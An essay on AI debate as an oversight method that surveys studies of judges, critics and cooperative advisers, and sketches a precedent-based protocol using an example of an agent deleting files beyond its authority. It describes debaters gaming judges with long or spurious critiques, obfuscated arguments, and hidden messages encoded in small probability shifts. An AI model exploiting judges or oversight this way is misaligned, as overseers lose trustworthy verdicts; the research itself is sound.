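When nobody has agreed on a list of factors, a debater can still test an analogy with critical questions. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, wasn't harmed, and concludes that a friend doesn't need it today. A good debater would ask whether today's weather is similar, whether the two people have similar skin, and whether the speaker has ever burned on a day like this.

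Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked 11 models to write three questions about each of 34 passages from debates and online discussions. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. An average of 56.65% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful across three automatic scoring methods. The true figure is probably a little higher, because a question counted as useless if it matched none of the questions that people had already labelled. Some models wrote formulaic questions that would fit almost any passage. About half the questions from two Qwen models were about either how the speaker addresses some related matter or what evidence the speaker provides for a claim.

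Models were worse at recognising useful questions. When they labelled questions without the collection to guide them, their agreement with people was at most 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.54, so the task is hard for people too.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won a competition on the same task, with a score of 67.6 after people had checked its questions. One model writes several candidate questions and another chooses three. In experiments with small models, mixing questions written with and without a description of the argument scheme gave the best results, with 62.4% of questions useful, compared with 57.7% when all were written without the description and 56.5% when all were written with it.

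The choice of questions was the weak point. In a further experiment, the selecting model's questions were useful 59.3% of the time, against 55.9% for questions picked at random. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5% from the same candidates, so the models had usually written enough good questions but failed to pick them out. These were small models from 2024, and current ones may choose much better. In a debate, the opponent might also choose better than a neutral selector, because it is trying to win and can see which questions the other side fails to answer.

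### Dividing the work

Once the debaters have agreed on the factors and the hierarchy, a program should compare the cases. It can list the distinctions, identify the significant ones, and check whether a precedent forces a decision. Anyone can rerun it, so the debaters have nothing to gain by arguing about its results. The program can also change one entry at a time to show which entries the answer depends on. In *Mason*, it would have shown that the whole exchange depended on whether the two drinks were identical.

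Language models are better suited to tasks that involve reading and writing. They can search a log for facts that might amount to a factor, draft the arguments and suggest critical questions. They tend to leave things out, which is a good reason to have both debaters search. A model that proposes a factor should quote the passage it relies on so that the opponent can check it. The checker in Zhang and Ashley's system could catch facts that a debater has attributed to the wrong case.

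Neither a program nor a single model should make the final decision about which factors a case has, which concerns they bear on or how strong the links are. The tests described here take these judgments as given, except for the tests on ascription, which used short invented passages that left little to dispute. The hospital's debaters could reasonably disagree about whether the three-week-old copy counts as a backup. A program could show that the recommendation depends on this, but the debaters would still have to argue about how many appointments the copy lacks and whether staff could recover them some other way.

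## How judges respond to debates

If the hospital's debaters disagree about whether the old copy counts as a backup, the judge has to decide who is right. Six papers from 2026 test how people or language models judge arguments by AI systems. None tests structured analogies, in which debaters compare cases by agreed factors and argue about which distinctions matter. But the papers show what judges get wrong in ordinary debates, and older psychological studies show how people judge legal analogies.

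### Correcting a mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably answer a question about US policy in the 1970s by saying that it merely explored the idea. The correct answer was that the policy restricted an existing market. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

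Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, accuracy slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%, though people became more confident.

The experiments involved 507 people in five conditions, with about 90 in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, judging by the percentages. The debate group started lower and finished only nine points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that debate beats consultancy by a wide margin.

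A separate group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, a difference that was not statistically significant. So it is unclear whether debate corrected people's broader beliefs or only their answers to the questions debated.

People had some sense of when they were right. Across the single-judge and group conditions, 61.3% of answers after a debate were correct, compared with 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

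The results for model judges were mixed. The table shows accuracy when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
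| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the models probably knew the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate, and it might confuse them. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt gave these judges conflicting instructions to answer from the false belief and to give it up if the arguments were good enough.

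Debaters had to follow one coherent line of reasoning, consistent with the general belief behind their answer. For example, a debater who said that US policy merely explored supersonic flight had to maintain throughout that no such aircraft existed. Carro and colleagues added this rule partly to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. Because developers train models to be truthful, a model defending a false answer might drift towards its opponent's position and express it in different words. It could say that the policy involved some research, which hardly contradicts the claim that the policy restricted a market.

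This is similar to a rule against moving the goalposts, but it fixes a debater's overall story rather than the meaning of each word. The requirement may have helped the judges by making the dishonest debater defend a large, implausible claim. Carro and colleagues applied it in consultancy and in every debate, so the accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain it produced.

### Does the judge check the objection?

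*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines more closely how model judges respond when a debater points out a mistake. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem. Another copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then labels the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

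The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Reviewers also read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
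|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

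In the three successful pairings, debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were a witness's testimony.

*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example of each outcome. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. (A subtree is a point together with everything that branches off it.) With *n* points, the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and an easy extra case, then approved the program. With a critic, the judge learned that the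 program's minimum was wrong, worked out the correct one for itself, tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In the second example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks and wrote in it that the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

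An objection to an analogy can fail in the same way. In the hospital debate, the judge can check the claim that "the appointments have no backup", but has little to check in "appointments matter more than bills". Even the first objection helps only if the judge looks at the records or asks someone who can.

The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both missing from the same two pairings, and there were only five pairings in total, so the results cannot show which condition matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The tasks had answers that a program could verify, which made good objections easy to confirm.

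Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who read the whole debate, so letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference. The rebuttal, which is the third step of HYPO's exchange, probably matters more for analogies, because a party can use it to downplay a distinction. A counterexample to a program has no equivalent reply, since the program either fails on that input or doesn't.

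### Persuasive arguments and formal wins

People often judge an argument without checking its claims. Robinson and colleagues compared how persuasive readers found debaters with how well the debaters did under formal rules. Their platform, PERSUASIO, follows Prakken's dialogue rules. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or retracting their own.

Thirteen computer science students debated, along with GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium in three configurations each, for a total of 22 debaters. In the first configuration, the model worked alone. In the second, several copies of the model with different roles drafted and selected its replies. The third used the same team but let it look up stored arguments.

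The study included 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models faced each other in 144, people faced models in 36, and people faced each other in 12. A debate was a draw if neither side had won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person took part.

To measure persuasiveness, Robinson and colleagues showed people two short excerpts from different debates and asked which of two debaters argued more persuasively. Seven people compared each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, giving 9,702 judgments. Robinson and colleagues then estimated a strength for each debater, in such a way that a debater of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability

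exp(*a*) ÷ (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

In the ranking based on readers' judgments of persuasiveness, all nine model configurations placed above all thirteen people, but the ranking based on the formal results was more mixed.

| Model configuration | Rank for persuasiveness | Rank under formal scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with stored arguments | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with stored arguments | 2 | 14 |
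| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, team | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, team with stored arguments | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, team | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, alone | 9 | 12 |

The student who ranked first under formal scoring ranked 15th for persuasiveness, and the most persuasive student ranked 20th under formal scoring.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are much better at sounding persuasive than at arguing well. The two most persuasive configurations support this, since they dropped to 13th and 14th under formal scoring. But three of the nine configurations did better under formal scoring, and the models' average rank fell only from 5th to 8th. Five students reached the top ten in the formal ranking, and the other eight finished below every model. The persuasiveness and formal rankings put about 62% of pairs of debaters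 in the same order, compared with about half for unrelated rankings.

Readers disagreed a great deal about individual excerpts, with agreement of 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers produced almost the same overall persuasiveness rankings.

A formal win is also weak evidence of who was right. A debater wins when the opponent gives up, so one who never concedes or retracts anything can't lose. The debating models themselves determined when they had lost, and some may concede more readily than others. Language models also classified the debaters' sentences and kept the commitment stores, so a misread sentence could change the result. The topic was political and had no agreed correct answer to check the result against.

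Small differences in rank are also hard to interpret because Robinson and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance and many pairs of debaters never met. Mistral Medium's second place is uncertain because it never faced a person when working alone. All three models are also old by current standards. The study gives some reason to doubt that the most persuasive debater has argued best, but it doesn't show that formal scoring leads to the truth.

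*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it. However, the 88 people who could afterwards identify that side had chosen it less often than the others (48% against 63%).

### What training does to the judge

Nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to win. Training could make matters worse, because a model that earns rewards for convincing a judge has a reason to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings instead of people.)

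In one experiment, researchers first trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, would accept. The judge approved more and more of them, but after a while fewer were correct, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that looked right. The researchers then added a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. Its accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more in practice because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop.

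The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew very long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Word limits of 50 to 150 prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues concede that a short critique may leave out something the judge needs. They think a trained debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debater.

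A word limit could help with analogies, since a debater with 150 words can't list thirty trivial differences between two jobs. It must choose the distinctions it thinks matter, which are the ones worth the judge's time. But the limit also leaves less room to explain why a distinction matters.

Kenton and colleagues also found that a weaker judge gave in to manipulation sooner, but an extra round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even if they make no difference to untrained debaters.

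### How people judge legal analogies

Judges may also want a comparison to succeed or fail. In Braman and Nelson (2007), *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning*, students read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination dispute and an earlier case cited as a precedent. The students were more likely to see the two cases as analogous when the earlier outcome supported the policy they favoured.

The effect was clearest when the cases were moderately similar, presumably because cases that are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common leave less room for opinion. Unfortunately, comparisons in a debate will often involve moderately similar cases, such as the billing and appointments jobs.

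Law students in a second experiment saw the cases somewhat differently from the other students, but legal training did not appear to reduce the influence of policy preferences. *Analogy Expertise and Experience* argues that knowledge and training shape which similarities people notice. Both could be true, since a lawyer may know better than most people which features matter and still be quicker to notice the ones that support a preferred result.

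Policy preferences are less of a worry when the question is whether a script will delete records. But a judge can begin to favour one side during the debate, and this may change how the judge sees the analogies. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to decide a fictional lawsuit. An investor, Jack Smith, had posted a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, and it went bankrupt and sued Smith for libel. Quest likened the Internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, while Smith likened it to a telephone system, which is not. They also disagreed about Smith's motives, the cause of the bankruptcy and three other points.

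Before hearing about the lawsuit, the students answered separate questions on the same points, such as how much the Internet resembles a newspaper. They answered them again after giving a verdict. Excluding six who changed sides, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Three quarters of them rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, even though they were split almost evenly.

Their ratings of the arguments had also moved towards the verdict each of them gave. Holyoak and Simon argue that people settle a confusing dispute by adjusting their view of each piece until the pieces fit together, so the emerging verdict and the evidence influence each other. Learning from the case doesn't easily explain the shift, because everyone read the same arguments. Logic doesn't require it either, since the Internet's resemblance to a newspaper has nothing to do with whether Smith was vindictive.

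Some students rated the arguments while waiting for another court's decision, before giving their final verdict. Simon and colleagues (2004) report that most of the change in ratings had happened by then, so it was not just an attempt to justify a choice already made. In further experiments, Holyoak and Simon found that people's memories of their original opinions also shifted, so a judge who says that an analogy was always convincing may sincerely misremember.

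*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports the same pattern in another legal dispute. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed to match.

These experiments used disputes without a clear right answer, so they don't show how often the shift leads to mistakes. The shift is still a serious problem for a debate that depends on an analogy, because the judge's opinion of the analogy may partly result from the verdict it is supposed to support. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues that this kind of reasoning causes errors in trials and that courts could adopt procedures to reduce them.

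One possible precaution is to ask the judge about the comparison before it is clear which side the answer will help. Before hearing that only the billing job had a backup, the hospital's judge could write down how much a backup matters when an agent moves records. The written answer would guard against faulty memory, as a commitment store does for debaters. The judge could still change the answer later, but would have to notice and explain the change.

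### Advisers who cooperate

If judges are this easily led, it may be better not to have debaters compete to persuade them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that two AI advisers who disagree should try to find the right answer together. At each turn, the advisers look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads it and decides.

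Advisers working this way on the hospital's question might trace their disagreement to whether staff could recover the appointments made in the last three weeks. One of them could then change its answer without losing anything. A debater defending an assigned answer cannot do that, and may redefine a word instead.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 hard multiple-choice questions where two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, and the table gives their average accuracy.

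| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Two advisers who cooperate | 62.1% |

Cooperation did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. Debate did very badly, considering that a judge choosing at random between the two proposed answers would have been right half the time. Judges who read the advisers' separate arguments did better than judges who watched the advisers argue with each other.

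However, a judge who always accepted the original answer of the more accurate adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than cooperation achieved. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, cooperation scored 56.5%, while always following Claude's original answer would have scored 64.4%. GPT-4o moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 50.3% of its choices, but from the right answer to a wrong one in 36.1%.

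The judge also contributed little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge almost never caught the error when both advisers settled on the wrong answer. With stronger judges, the advantage disappeared and debate did about three points better.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason honestly, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat either method. But people may not know whether a model is honest. In a debate, the opponent at least has a reason to expose a dishonest model's falsehoods. In a cooperative discussion, a dishonest adviser only needs to persuade its partner, because the judge will probably accept whatever they agree on.

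Cooperation therefore seems better suited to narrowing a dispute than to settling it. The hospital's advisers could work out together how many appointments are missing from the old copy and which ones staff could recover from other records. If they still disagreed about whether the copy was good enough, they could argue that point before the judge.

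## A debate protocol with rules for analogies

Rules could narrow a dispute even when the debaters don't want to cooperate. In the protocol sketched here, a program works out which questions past cases settle, and the judge decides the rest. The protocol only illustrates how the legal models might fit together in AI debate, and nobody has built or tested it.

Before any debate, the organisation responsible for the AI system writes a list of factors and defines each one. It also builds a case base that records the factors, outcome and reason of each precedent. A debate then runs like this:

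1. A debater who cites a precedent lists the factors of the current case and quotes the evidence for each. It also states its reason, meaning the factors that it says are enough to decide the current case.
2. The opponent may dispute a factor, name a distinction or cite a counterexample.
3. The program compares the current case with every precedent, including any that neither debater cited. It lists the relevant differences and reports whether a precedent forces a decision. It also reports whether either debater's reason contradicts a precedent.
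4. A debater may change its reason. The system logs the old reason, the new one and the objection that came between them, and the program runs again.
5. If the debaters disagree about what a word means, the opponent cross-examines earlier copies of the debater who used it.
6. The judge rules on whatever remains, such as a disputed factor or a trade-off that no precedent settles.

Leaving the judge so little to do has some theoretical support. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can decide a problem, it can do so with the judge reading only a tiny part of the transcript. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the problem's length, so making a problem a thousand times longer adds only a few bits. But the result limits only how much the judge reads, and that small part may still be hard to judge.

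*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar approach to the case where a person consults a single model. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. In the sketched protocol, the program compares lists without error, but nobody can guarantee a limit on how often a judge will accept a factor that doesn't apply.

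### Did the agent exceed its authority?

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent deletes some files. One debater argues that the agent exceeded its authority, and the other argues that it did not. The case base has two precedents, P1 and P2.

| Factor | Favours | P1 (exceeded) | P2 (within authority) | Current case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: nobody can undo the deletion | Exceeded | Yes | No | Yes |
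| E2: the files belonged to another person | Exceeded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W1: the instruction covered the folder | Within authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W2: nobody had used the files for a long time | Within authority | Yes | No | No |
| W3: the user had approved similar deletions | Within authority | No | Yes | Yes |

The reason for the decision in P1 was E1 and E2 together. In P2 it was W3 alone.

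The first debater cites P1. Both parts of P1's reason apply again, but unlike in P1, the user had approved similar deletions, so the program lists W3 as a relevant difference. It does not list W2, which gave the agent's defender an argument in P1 but does not apply here, because losing that argument only strengthens the case against the agent.

The second debater cites P2, whose reason also applies to the current case. The program lists E1 as a relevant difference, because someone could have undone the deletion in P2. Each precedent differs from the current case in one relevant way, so neither forces a decision.

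P1 established that E1 and E2 together outweigh W1 and W2, and P2 established that W3 outweighs E2. Neither settles whether the user's earlier approvals still protect the agent when nobody can undo what it did, so the judge now has to decide only that question.

### Changing the reason

Suppose the agent's defender first gives W3 as its reason. The opponent objects that a user who approves deletions in one folder may not want them in another. The defender then narrows its reason to "W1 and W3", so that earlier approvals count only if the instruction also covered the folder. The program accepts this change because no precedent ranks E1 and E2 above W1 and W3 together.

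The log shows the judge that the defender is now claiming less. If the judge can set precedents, the narrower reason will also settle fewer later cases. Five factors allow 32 possible cases, and the table shows how many would have a forced decision after each ruling.

| Ruling in the current case | Reason | Possible cases with a forced decision |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 12 |
| Within authority | W3 | 20 |
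| Within authority | W1 and W3 | 16 |
| Exceeded | E1 | 18 |
| Exceeded | E1 and E2 | 14 |

Suppose the defender changes its reason from W3 to W1 alone, arguing that the instruction covered the folder and that nothing else matters. P1 already ranked E1 and E2 above W1 and W2 together, so W1 cannot outweigh them by itself, and the program reports the contradiction.

A decision for the agent is still possible, but not for this reason, so a program that looked only for forced decisions would miss the problem. The reason model avoids this because, as Prakken explains, Horty also requires a court to choose a reason that keeps the case base consistent. Under the same rule, the other debater cannot rely on E2 alone, because W3 ranks above E2 in P2.

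The program can't catch a change in what W3 means. Suppose the user's earlier approvals were all for deleting temporary files, and this time the agent deleted a colleague's draft reports. When the opponent points this out, the defender replies that "similar deletions" means deletions in the same folder. The list still marks W3 as present, so the program doesn't flag the change.

The opponent can ask earlier copies of the defender what makes two deletions similar. If the copies say the files must be of the same type, the judge can see that the meaning of "similar" has changed and may decide that W3 does not apply. P1 would then have no relevant differences from the current case and would force a decision against the agent. If the copies say the files must be in the same folder, the defender has been consistent, but the opponent can still ask whether "similar" meant the same thing in P2.

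E1 matters just as much. If someone can restore the files, the current case has exactly the same factors as P2, which forces a decision for the agent. The program could find this by changing one entry at a time, then flag E1 and W3 as the entries for the judge to check most carefully.

### Who writes the list?

If the organisation fixes the list of factors in advance, debaters can't invent a new factor when they are losing. But the list may leave out something important, such as the fact that the agent asked for permission and got no reply.

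Letting debaters add factors freely would make precedents almost useless. Suppose the judge has rejected W3, so P1 forces a decision against the agent. The defender could avoid that decision by adding a factor for a nearly full disk, since no such problem appears in the record of P1.

A reasonable compromise is to let a debater propose a new factor if it explains why the factor matters and the judge agrees. Someone would then have to recheck the old cases for that factor, because a case record that doesn't mention disk space doesn't show that the disk had plenty. This could take a lot of work, and some of the evidence may no longer exist.

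Whoever records the reasons for past decisions also has a good deal of power. With E1 and E2 as its reason, P1 forces a decision in four of the 32 possible cases. If its recorded reason were E1 alone, P1 would force a decision in eight. The company that builds the agent benefits from lenient precedents and from narrow reasons for strict ones, so people outside the company should be able to challenge both the precedents and the recorded reasons.

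### Who must prove a disputed factor?

Sometimes the debaters can't establish whether a factor applies, such as whether an engineer could restore the files. If each side must prove the factors that help it, E1 doesn't count and P2 forces a decision for the agent. If the protocol instead presumes that a deletion is permanent until someone shows otherwise, the decision stays open.

The second rule seems better for overseeing an agent, because the agent could have made a copy before it deleted anything. The agent's defender should also have to prove W3, since the agent could have kept a record of the user's approvals. But a judge who follows these rules will sometimes blame an agent for other people's poor records. An agent trained on such verdicts might ask for permission so often that people stop reading its requests.

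Debaters could give probabilities for disputed factors, but some scoring rules would reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives an example in which the honest probability is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever turned out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The paper proposes a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily enough that the honest probability scores best on average.

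### How debaters might game the rules

A debater can avoid the check on reasons by listing every factor on its side, because in an open case a full list never contradicts a precedent. "W1 and W3" is already the full list for the agent's defender. The protocol could reward shorter reasons, since they settle more later cases, but this would tempt debaters to say that one factor is enough when the decision needs two.

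Debaters might also dispute every entry to exhaust the opponent or confuse the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that in another team's training experiment, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. In their own experiments, a critic lost reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the word limit. A similar penalty could apply to disputes that the judge rejects, but it would also discourage honest debaters from raising doubts they can't yet prove.

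Barnes and Christiano had a related problem with debaters who kept returning to the same question, so the debate never reached a point the judge could settle. They made debaters give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither debater is willing, the debate ends. If one is, it chooses which point to pursue. If both are, the system picks one at random to choose. This could work for disputed factors too, but the deduction needs to be small enough that an honest debater can expose several false entries without losing too much of its score.

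A debater can also mislead while filling in every entry truthfully. Barnes and Christiano addressed this in the physics debates by adding a question to each round about which answer the round's claims best support. In the deletion case, this question would let the opponent accept every entry for P2 and still argue that approval to delete ten files gives little support for deleting 40,000.

### The work left for an honest debater

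All of this makes more work for an honest debater. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, they reached about 30 steps before expanding half of the argument. The debaters' answers to these small questions were often close. The largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to expect.

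They also point out that experts are often right for reasons they can't break into steps that a layperson could check. An experienced administrator may know at once that nobody should have deleted the draft reports, but struggle to name an earlier case that shows it. If citing a case requires a page of entries, an honest debater may leave out a good comparison.

To reduce the debaters' work, the system can copy a precedent's factors from the case base, so that they only have to describe the current case. It can also let them omit evidence for any factor both sides accept. Debaters who don't cite a case shouldn't have to use the format.

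### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose the agent's defender disputes E1 by claiming that all 40,000 deleted files have copies on old backup tapes. The colleague's project no longer runs, so both debaters have good reason to think at least one file is gone. But each file takes an engineer an hour to check. The defender divides the files into ten groups and says every group is complete. The opponent doesn't know which group to attack, and if the judge accepts the claim, P2 decides the case for the agent.

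This is an obfuscated argument, and the rules for citing cases do nothing about it. The program checks only whether E1 is on the list, and cross-examination can't reveal which file is missing.

Barnes and Christiano believe that a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied. The debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports its answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. It will end up either defending something true or having many false assumptions to use, one of which will probably help.

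The judge can't easily tell this from an honest argument. In both cases, one debater presents a long chain of plausible steps and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. Almost every step the judge checks will be correct, even in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test can show that it has prime factors smaller than itself without identifying them. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that there are no such factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always say which one would be able to find the factors. (They don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why the absence of a known factor proves nothing.)

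### Making the first debater locate the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change which debater has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right. It is rewarded only if it correctly identifies the direction of an error, and a larger error earns a larger reward. The debate continues this way until a person judges the last small claim.

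In the backup example, the estimator could say that each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of containing the missing file. The prover doesn't know where the file is either, so the group it picks is probably complete, and the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that group into ten again, the error shrinks to about one point. So the prover gains almost nothing from an argument that would have won an ordinary debate. In effect, the protocol puts the burden of proof on the prover, which loses if neither debater can find the flaw.

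The method also requires honest arguments to be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. (The version of July 2026 corrects a mistake in how the first version defined this.)

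Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, the conclusion changes only if at least a quarter of those supporting studies (a sixth of all studies) turn out to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. The claim about backup tapes is far less stable, because one missing file out of 40,000 makes it false, so *ρ* is 40,000.

A dishonest prover still loses on average if its argument is unstable, but an honest prover with an unstable argument may lose too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says the protocol gives no answer to questions where the honest prover's argument is unstable, and would be of little use if there were too many of them.

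The method can also require a lot of computation, because the estimator's computation in the proof grows with 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if the prover divides its argument into a few parts at a time.

### The October 2026 protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The first debater, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones and gives an answer to each. If the second debater, Bob, shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with a higher probability for those the conclusion depends on more, and the debate continues on that claim.

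Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and both sides agree to follow the majority. If the majority doesn't support it, at least 17 of her 66 papers must be wrong, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the assumption, Bob can win by pointing out that a single wrong paper would change the result.

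The chance of catching a false claim falls with each level of the argument. If *ρ* is 4 and the argument has three levels, a single debate catches Alice with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her. That is a lot of debates, but if each claim splits into 99 parts at each of the three levels, checking every claim would mean checking nearly a million.

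This protocol also offers stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The paper also proves that, for arguments broken down in this way, no protocol can do much better using only people's judgments, without information about how they reach them.

In the deletion case, Bob could defeat the claim about the backup tapes by saying that one missing file would overturn it, even if all 40,000 files were on the tapes. It would be better to have a program compare the tapes with a list of the deleted files. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that debaters supply machine-checked proofs of exact claims and use debate for the fuzzier ones.

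Forced decisions can also be sensitive to a single wrong entry. For P1 to force a decision against the agent, E1 and E2 must apply and W3 must not, so the argument fails if any of these three entries is wrong. A judge can easily check three entries, but a precedent in CATO's domain might depend on 26. This is another reason to keep lists of factors short and compare cases one issue at a time.

### True statements with a slant

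A debater can also influence the judge without defending anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. The debater could choose evidence that also leads the judge to believe poor maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody had asked about the cause.

They demonstrate the problem in a formal protocol where one debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation, and the other objects if a report is too inaccurate. The first debater can push every report slightly up or down to convey a hidden message. Each change is too small to justify an objection, but the judge can learn more of the message as the steps accumulate. The verdict is still about as likely to be correct as it would be without the message.

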